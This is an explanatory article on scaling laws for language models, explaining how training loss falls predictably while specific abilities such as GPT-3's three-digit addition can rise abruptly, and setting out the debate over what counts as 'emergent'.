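# Predictable training loss and unpredictable specific abilities in large AI models

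## Training loss, scaling laws and test scores

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers have improved these models largely by making training runs bigger, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more text and more computing power. As the runs grow, the average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers can fit to small models and use to forecast the error of larger ones. Scores on particular tasks, such as arithmetic or exam questions, are much less regular. Some stay near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply, and some fall before they rise. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know, before paying to train a model, what it will be able to do and whether any of its abilities will be dangerous.

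### Next-token prediction and its error

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right token. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Training loss, or simply loss, is the average cross-entropy over many tokens. A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.40 on the two. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better.

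Some papers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

### The scaling law

Most later work on the subject builds on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law in each of model size, amount of data and computing power, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. Under a power law, each doubling of one of these quantities multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, cut the loss by about 5 per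 cent. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that is now the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite network, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

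The same team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which is a perplexity of about 7. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. This is higher than Chinchilla's because Gopher's larger data penalty outweighs its smaller size penalty. Returns also diminish quickly, so a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would take a hundred times the computation but only lower the predicted loss to about 1.81.

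Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated these constants using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a published plot. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to spoil the fit. With their constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.97. The total is almost unchanged, but the floor E is higher and the data penalty is less than half its former size. So the formula can be reliable for predicting the loss of a model close to those in the sample, and much less reliable for predicting where the curve finally flattens.

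Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a bigger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as the amount of computing raised to the power 0.73; Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5. For ten times as much computing, Kaplan recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Developers had been following advice close to Kaplan's. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

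Hoffmann's answer has held up. To explain why Kaplan's differed, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues rebuilt Kaplan's set-up and corrected it one step at a time in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). On their main dataset, the exponent started at 0.84. (Kaplan's raw fit gave 0.88, which a correction for batch size lowered to 0.73.) Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the training steps grow from zero, lowered it to 0.60. Choosing the batch size and optimizer settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50. Hoffmann had attributed the discrepancy to the way the step size shrinks later in training, but that accounted for very little of it.

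Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from Hoffmann's formula but counted parameters as Kaplan had, leaving out the embedding tables that turn tokens into numbers. Over Kaplan's range of model sizes, this gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. In both explanations, the discrepancy comes from the small models, where details of counting and tuning that hardly matter in a large model can change the slope of the fitted line.

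A close fit within the sampled range does not guarantee the right slope. In the first, uncorrected reproduction by Porian and colleagues, a straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model size, yet its slope was wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them far past that ratio. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Two models that cost the same to train can therefore differ greatly in size and in the amount of text they were trained on.

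### What "predictable" requires

OpenAI used this kind of regularity to forecast the loss of GPT-4, and the word "predictable" is fair. It comes with conditions, though.

One condition for predicting loss is a fixed mix of data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and found nearly the same rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens (exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code). But the loss itself depends more on the data. Chinchilla's error per byte on code from GitHub was about half its error on ordinary web pages, because code is more repetitive. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that some of their constants depended on the vocabulary and tokenization, and so had no fundamental meaning. A developer who changes the data therefore has to fit a new curve. Hoffmann's fits also come from runs that made less than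 one full pass through their data, so they do not cover runs that repeat it many times.

The other condition is good tuning. Before a run, developers choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters by training models of 4 to 34 million parameters with random hyperparameter configurations. They fitted a scaling law to the best results at each size and checked its forecasts on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

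Small models are more sensitive to their training configuration than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The smooth curve therefore describes well-tuned runs, and a poorly tuned run can have a much higher loss. Searching for good configurations is practical with small models because each run takes so little compute. By the paper's estimate, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

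Even thorough tuning did not make long-range extrapolation reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, because each one produced a different estimate of the floor E. The refit of Hoffmann's constants exposed the same weakness. Lourie and colleagues also assume that models with equal loss have similar abilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

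Training results also depend on chance. A number called the random seed determines a run's random starting parameters and the shuffled order of its data, so two runs with the same size, data and hyperparameters but different seeds produce different networks. Lourie and colleagues held the seeds constant so that differences between runs would come mainly from the hyperparameters. Their statistical model treats the seed's effect on loss as bell-shaped noise around an average. This does not establish that the seed's effect on a particular ability is equally mild.

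These laws all describe pretraining, the first and largest phase of next-token prediction. Developers then shape the model for use in post-training, for instance by training it on examples of good answers, or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Post-training can change test scores a great deal, and the formula above has no term for it.

### Ways of scoring a task

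To find out what a model can do, people test it on downstream tasks, which are specific tests such as addition or exam questions rather than next-token prediction in general. Lower loss usually brings better scores on these tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in 2 and did worse in 4. One of the four was college mathematics, where Chinchilla scored 32 per cent and Gopher 37. That subject has only 100 questions, so the gap could be due to chance.

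A test score also depends on how the test is scored. For example, a model might be asked to add 47 and 85, where the answer is 132 and each digit is one token. It might give the correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, each given the correct digits before it. In the middle position, it gives a higher probability, 0.5, to 2, the digit a pupil would get by forgetting to carry, so it writes 122.

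Suppose a multiple-choice version has the options 132, 122, 142 and 112. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The tester takes the model's probability for each option, ignores all other possible outputs, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Say the results are 0.40 for 132, 0.50 for 122 and 0.05 for each of the others.

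| Method | How it works | Score for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the written answer is identical to the right one, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Token edit distance | Fewest single-token insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn the written answer into the right one; 0 is best | 1 |
| Log-likelihood | Natural logarithm of the probability of the whole right answer; 0 is best | −1.24 |
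| Multiple-choice accuracy | 1 if the right option has the highest probability of those on offer, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | Sum over the options of the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest); 0 is best | 0.615 |

Exact match gives no credit for the two correct digits, so an answer of 9,000,000 would also have scored 0. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this property when they used the metric in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Token edit distance does reflect how close the model was. Log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, here 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288, regardless of what the model wrote. It is the closest of the five to training loss, because its negative divided by the three tokens is the model's cross-entropy on this answer, 0.41. A score that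 gives credit for partial progress is called a continuous metric.

The Brier score is also continuous, but it should be compared with the score for random guessing. A model that assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four options scores 0.75. Du and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that improving from a worse score to 0.75 only brings a model up to random guessing.

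Accuracy and the Brier score also depend on how probability is spread over the wrong options. Suppose the model still gives the right answer, 132, a probability of 0.40 among the options, but now gives each wrong option 0.20. The right answer's probability among all possible outputs can stay at 0.288, which leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. The Brier score nevertheless improves from 0.615 to 0.48, and accuracy jumps from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues traced much of the irregularity of multiple-choice scores to this dependence on the wrong options. Across five families of models, they found that the log-likelihood of the right answer followed computing power closely, while accuracy followed it much less closely.

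## The claim that average loss is predictable and particular abilities are not

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described large models as a paradoxical mix of high predictability and high unpredictability. Developers who know what resources will go into training can forecast a model's loss on a broad range of text, but they cannot say beforehand which specific capabilities the model will have, what people will ask of it or what it will answer. By the paper's own account, the individual points had already appeared in other research. The paper combined them and described their practical implications.

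The case for predictability rests on two claims. Scaling laws directly support the first, that loss falls smoothly with scale. The second, that lower loss tends to go with better scores across many tasks, describes a looser relationship that holds on average. Ganguli and colleagues stress that it does not imply smooth progress on any particular task.

Their reason is that any one task is a tiny part of the model's output distribution, so it can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 0.01 to 0.99. It has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by less than five millionths of a nat.

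Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average because individual data points vary more than averages do. The comparison explains how an average can be smooth while its parts are erratic. But it gives no reason to expect any one part to improve suddenly and stay improved, since a warm day is usually random variation around the average. The researchers say it is unclear when or why abrupt gains happen.

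### Arithmetic, exams and programs

Their evidence consists of three published cases. The best known is addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the percentage of sums that each size got right after seeing 50 worked examples in its prompt:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 |
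| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 |

On three-digit sums, every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1 per cent. The score then rose to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The first six figures in that column gave little reason to expect the last one. The rise in the two-digit column was easier to anticipate because it started at smaller model sizes.

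The table cannot show how sudden the rise from 8 to 80 per cent was, because OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The rise could have happened anywhere in that thirteenfold range. Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, the largest model got only 34 per cent of three-digit sums right.

The second case is the MMLU exams, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, reports that the full model beat the smaller ones in 55 of the 57 subjects, usually by a large margin. The exceptions were abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, where scale seemed to hurt. Forecasters had predicted a lower overall score. But the jump is between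 two widely separated model sizes, because the next-largest Gopher model had 7.1 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as the full model.

The third case, program synthesis, is the weakest. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gave Google models short Python exercises that an entry-level programmer could solve. They sampled 80 attempts at each exercise and ran every attempt against three tests. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the share of attempts that worked rose from 6 to 13 per cent as the model grew from 68 billion to about 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

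Austin and colleagues also counted the exercises that at least one of the 80 attempts solved. That share rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size, reaching about 60 per cent. The same attempts gave a more regular curve under this count than under the other, which anticipates the later argument that scoring methods produce many abrupt gains. Results also depended on the prompt. Giving the largest model three worked examples instead of none raised its share of successful attempts from 10 to 17 per cent, about as much as the doubling in size had.

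All three results come from older models, and current models do these tasks routinely. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, got 100 and 99 per cent of three-digit additions right when given a single worked example. These sums involved no carrying, which makes them easier than GPT-3's, but the GPT-3 model of similar size had scored below 1 per cent. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5, reasoning at full length, got 98.4 per cent of additions right to 15 significant digits. The size at which GPT-3 began to add was therefore specific to that model and its training, rather than a fixed threshold for addition.

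### How common abrupt gains were

Three chosen examples cannot show how often abrupt jumps occur. Ganguli and colleagues could say only that, in their experience, such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare", and they called for a systematic study.

The largest body of evidence at the time came from BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark. Researchers at Google had asked others in the field for difficult and varied tests of language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers contributed to the 204 tasks, and on most of them scores improved smoothly with size. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that on some of the other tasks, larger models did no better than small ones. On about 5 per cent of tasks, the organisers found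 what they called breakthroughs, rapid jumps in performance at a threshold that varied with the task and the model. One task asked which film a row of emojis stood for. Performance jumped when the organisers asked for free text, but rose more gradually when they offered a choice of answers.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reported a much higher figure from nearly the same tasks. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, two of its co-authors looked for tasks on which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. Of 210 BIG-bench tasks, they classed 67 as emergent, 58 as smoothly improving and 45 as flat, with no model better than chance. The other 40 fitted none of these categories, often because the results were noisy or unrelated to scale, and on five of them larger models did worse.

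The emergent share was 32 per cent on one criterion, and the breakthrough share was about 5 per cent on another. The higher figure depends on judgement, as the paper acknowledges, because "near chance" has no exact boundary. For 25 of the 67 tasks, the first model to rise above chance was the largest in the comparison, the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, so a single data point makes up the whole rise.

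In the same exercise, the co-authors checked whether certain kinds of task were more likely to be emergent and found no clear trend, so the subject of a task was a poor guide to whether scores on it would jump. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the most famous examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

Results from other models are a better guide. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models and trained a small neural network to predict scores they had held back. It explained 95 per cent of the variation on ordinary tasks and 94 per cent on emergent ones. An arithmetic task known for its abrupt gain was among the easiest to predict. Ye and colleagues suggest that this was because the training data included the same jump in other models, or in the same model with a different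 number of worked examples. When they withheld all results for certain model families on certain tasks, the explained variation fell to 86 per cent. This is a weaker kind of prediction than Ganguli and colleagues had in mind, since a developer training the largest model yet has no results from earlier models of that size.

### A growing list of cases

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also includes cases from outside BIG-bench. One is the Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. More scale turned out to be enough. PaLM had the same general design and later scored above chance, but only in its largest version, which used about eight times as much computation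 as GPT-3.

Some of the other cases are techniques that help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only far larger ones. Another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so that threshold was not fixed. Factors other than scale mattered within BIG-bench too. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, did not.

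Jason Wei, the paper's lead author, later extended the collection in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists the 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 of the MMLU subjects, 7 abilities from individual papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. The total makes the evidence look broader than it is, because nearly a third of the list comes from comparing two models on one benchmark. For 44 of the MMLU subjects, the ability first appeared in Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters, and the next smaller Chinchilla model had 7 billion.

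### Safe to build, hard to foresee

Ganguli and colleagues were mainly interested in how the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities affects developers' incentives. Scaling laws let a company calculate how much it will cost to reach a given loss. If the company also finds a valuable output that improves smoothly with loss, it can estimate the return. Having both figures "de-risks" the investment, in their word, whereas most speculative research offers neither. The company does not need to know which search queries or programming jobs a new model will improve, since its revenue depends on the average over all of them.

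Estimates of the cost are more reliable than estimates of the return, which depends on finding a commercially valuable output. To illustrate, the team tested language models as simple recommendation systems, which have obvious commercial value, and found that they improved with scale even with very little specialised training data.

The unpredictability of particular abilities matters when a developer deploys a model, because a harmful ability might be absent from every small model it tests and present in the large one it releases. People can also ask a model almost anything, so some abilities may go unnoticed even after training. Harm can also increase gradually. In the team's experiments, the toxicity of generated text rose smoothly with model size.

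These two claims together led Ganguli and colleagues to expect that more organisations would build ever larger models, with strong motives to release them despite uncertainty about what they could do. They noted that companies in several countries had announced a burst of models of GPT-3's size about a year after GPT-3. That timing is consistent with their account, but the companies may also have simply been copying a successful product, and Ganguli and colleagues list prestige among the motives.

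### Whether more abilities will follow

Researchers also disagree about whether new abilities will keep appearing as models grow. Wei took the length of his list as a sign that further scaling would unlock more. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more doubtful in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, written when GPT-4o was a current model. They argued that scaling laws describe only perplexity, which hardly matters to users, and that no comparable law governs the new abilities users care about. Larger models had brought new abilities so far, they argued, but no known regularity guaranteed that this would continue.

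They are right that falling loss does not guarantee any particular ability. But calling perplexity "more or less irrelevant" goes too far, because models with lower loss have usually scored better across a broad set of tasks, as Chinchilla did against Gopher in most MMLU subjects. The lack of a law for particular abilities is also no evidence of a coming plateau. Their separate argument for a plateau was that language models may learn only the tasks represented in their training data, in which case extra data would stop helping once it contained no new tasks. They described the evidence on this as incomplete and leaned towards the sceptical side.

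Models have continued to gain abilities since then. This is evidence against an early plateau in AI progress, but it tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about scaling alone less directly, because some of the progress has come from other sources. For example, in the same tests as its additions, GPT-5 got 14 per cent of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 98 per cent with full reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed, in a footnote, that new abilities would become predictable if someone found a metric that changed smoothly, but they doubted that this would be easy, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

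## Abruptness, unpredictability and emergence are three different claims

Researchers who call an ability emergent may mean that its score rose abruptly, that nobody could have forecast the rise, or that the larger model differs in kind from the smaller one. Much of the argument about emergent abilities mixes these claims. For example, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines emergent abilities by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. But either can occur without the other, and neither establishes whether the larger model differs in kind.

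### The three definitions

Abruptness describes the shape of a curve. A rise is abrupt if most of it happens within a small part of the range on the horizontal axis. BIG-bench introduced a measure of this called breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) defines it, for a family of models ordered by size, as the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the typical change from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared change). A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean instead of the median, so one big jump lowers it.

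Eight models whose scores rise in equal steps get 7 on both breakthroughness and linearity. Across the eight GPT-3 models, scores on three-digit addition rise by 80.25 points, with a typical step of 0.25, which gives a breakthroughness of 321. Their linearity is 2.9. On two-digit addition, breakthroughness is only 33.

Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the forecaster's evidence, so a claim of unpredictability is incomplete without a description of that evidence. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. At some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400, each one abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed the first time. The best published formula for the timing uses only the training configuration, which was the same for all 30, so it predicts the same step for every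 run.

Howe also tracked a component inside the network that attends to the preceding token, which the copying mechanism needs. It formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. Forecast ranges based on it, typically 300 steps wide, contained the correct step in all 15 held-out runs. A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. An event that was unpredictable from the configuration could therefore be predicted from the network's internals. But in an artificial language where attending to the preceding token was useful for other reasons, the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 runs that Howe had designed to prevent the copying ability from forming. Also requiring an early change in behaviour removed the false alarms.

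Emergence, in the sense the physicist Philip Anderson made famous, means that a difference in quantity has become a difference in kind. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but twice the weight, and it inverts a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so it stays left- or right-handed, a lasting property that ammonia lacks. Some of Anderson's other examples, such as crystals, form suddenly, but there is no sudden step between these molecules.

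In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) applied Anderson's idea to machine learning, using "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" for only the sharp ones. For example, a nuclear reaction starts only once enough uranium is packed densely together. Division of labour emerges gradually, because nearly everyone in a small population has to farm or hunt, while a growing population can support more and more other trades.

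| Case | Abrupt? | Predictable, and from what? | Different in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezing as it cools | Yes | Yes, from earlier freezings | Yes |
| Division of labour as a population grows | No | Roughly, from societies that grew earlier | Yes |
| A score that gains a steady but unknown amount with each doubling of scale | No | No, if only one model has taken the test | No |
| Training loss of a larger model | No | Yes, from well-tuned smaller runs on the same data | No |
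| GPT-3's three-digit addition | Yes, at the sizes OpenAI trained | No, from the scores of the six smallest models | Unsettled |
| Copying in Howe's models | Yes, over training steps | Timing in each run: no, from the configuration; yes, from the internal signal | Unsettled |

Measurements of liquid water between 20 and 5 degrees would suggest that further cooling produces colder liquid. Only someone who has seen water freeze could predict that it will. Ye and colleagues' predictor had data on other models' jumps in arithmetic, which are the equivalent of earlier freezings.

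A rise can be smooth and still be unpredictable. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li made this objection to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's work. Their paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and in that sense, Li said, the abilities are "still unpredictable".

### From "absent" to "unpredictable"

An ability can be absent from smaller models and still be predictable from their performance. Suppose four models of increasing size score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on an exam with a pass mark of 60. Only the largest passes, but extrapolating from the other three scores would have predicted this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have. Its introduction adds that "thus" nobody can predict them by simply extrapolating the performance of smaller models,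 but this does not follow from the definition.

CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy research centre, makes the same point with basketball. Professional players have abilities they lacked at age five, and they gained them through steady improvement. CSET also notes that the one-sentence definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both.

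The missing premise is that the smaller models' scores are flat. The paper supplies it later, where it describes performance as near random up to a threshold. A line drawn through flat points stays flat, so in that case extrapolation misses the later rise. Wei defends the concept of emergence on the same ground in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

Even then, the argument rules out only one forecasting method, extending the same score from the same family of models. The paper's abstract goes further and calls emergent abilities "an unpredictable phenomenon". That claim also requires that the forecaster have no other useful evidence, and the paper's own results weaken this premise. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, cross-entropy on the right answers improved across model sizes whose ordinary scores were still close to chance. The small models' results therefore contained some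 information about the later rise in scores. Wei and his co-authors could not use it to predict the scale at which the rise would happen, but someone else might be able to.

The paper also blurs Steinhardt's distinction. It adapts its general definition of emergence from his, then says this kind of qualitative change is "also known as a phase transition", a term Steinhardt reserved for sharp changes.

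Wei concedes that "absent in smaller models" is trivially true of most tasks if the models are small enough, since a model with one or two parameters can only guess. He thinks the important contrast is how far ahead one can forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, whereas other behaviour is unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, object that OpenAI knew its target in advance and designed its training to be predictable, while nobody had planned the BIG-bench results as a forecasting exercise. This is a good objection, because part of the contrast may come from the effort put into the forecasts, and we can't tell how much from Wei's comparison.

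### The choice of horizontal axis

A curve can be abrupt when plotted against one measure of scale and smooth when plotted against another. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* mainly uses training computation. Plotting against parameter count gave similar curves, because most model families of the time increased the two roughly in proportion. Chinchilla and Gopher show that the two need not increase together. The paper also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity and concluded that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* goes further and replaces size and computation with training loss.

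Performance can also be tracked over training steps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a set of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The study used five model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied by seed, and some of the smaller models never showed one. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the jump occurred for all ten seeds.

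Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The ability appears abruptly within a single run, but the average over many runs can be much smoother. If ten runs each improve suddenly at a different time, their average rises in ten small steps. Researchers could therefore accurately describe the same ability as abrupt or gradual, depending on whether they plot one run or the average.

The spacing of the horizontal axis also affects how abrupt an improvement looks. Most plots of emergent abilities use a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling takes up the same width. If models scored 1 per cent for every billion parameters, their scores would form a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would be evenly spaced and score 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 per cent, so the curve would look nearly flat and then rise steeply.

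GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is not such an illusion, but the choice of axis changes where the curve is steepest. The score rose by 0.04 points per extra billion parameters between 2.7 and 6.7 billion, by 1.2 between 6.7 and 13 billion, and by 0.44 between 13 and 175 billion. Per doubling of size, however, the rise was steepest in the last range, at 19 points compared with 8 in the range before. Wei replotted results for a similar set of arithmetic problems on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion. He prefers the logarithmic axis because developers increase size by multiplying, as when Google trained PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

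With so few model sizes, a gap between two models can look like a jump. Rogers and Luccioni expect that intermediate models would show a smooth transition. The breakthroughness formula makes the problem worse because it uses the order of the models but not how far apart they are. Suppose OpenAI had trained four more models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and their scores on three-digit addition had risen in equal steps. Breakthroughness would drop from 321 to 10.7, even though the original eight models' scores would be the same. Twelve models on a perfectly straight line would get 11.

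Wei accepts that performance might look smooth across a fine enough series of model sizes. He replies that it would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that one couldn't predict the rise from the flat part. This is a sound defence of the claim that small models' scores don't predict the rise, but in making it he gives up the claim that the rise is instantaneous. The critics had sparse data too. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo ran their tests in 2023, OpenAI offered the public only four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

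For people who have to respond to new abilities, time is often the most useful axis. If the computation used for the largest models grew fourfold a year, a rise spread over a hundredfold range of computation would take a little over three years, and one spread over a tenfold range would take about 20 months. A rise that is smooth over time can still surprise people. According to CSET, Steinhardt asked researchers in 2021 to forecast language models' test scores for 2022, and their forecasts were far too low. Their forecasts a year later were much more accurate.

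### Other meanings of "emergent"

In an older usage, "emergent" means roughly "not designed". Programmers choose a network's structure and training algorithm, but they don't program in facts such as that apples grow on trees. CSET points out that every ability of a trained network is emergent in this sense. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) uses the word this way, for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This meaning covers abilities that improve smoothly as well as those that jump.

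The ambiguity has had some effect outside research. CSET reports that the US House Science Committee described the emergent abilities paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", citing Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Their argument about all-or-nothing scoring bears on whether abilities appear sharply and unpredictably, but it is not evidence that developers know or choose what their models will learn.

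Complexity science, which studies how large systems behave as wholes, has a stricter meaning. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require at least a new, simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following a single molecule. No discontinuity is necessary. The paper lists five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

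- Adding more generic components produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds a new set of basic units, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task lets it do different ones.

A sudden rise in a test score does not by itself meet any of these criteria. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once a programmer adds its last control loop. Its performance jumps at that point, but nobody would call the result emergent. They also doubt the comparison with freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of human writing, or both. They want evidence about a language model's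 internals as well as its behaviour, because training shapes every component of the model on structured human knowledge.

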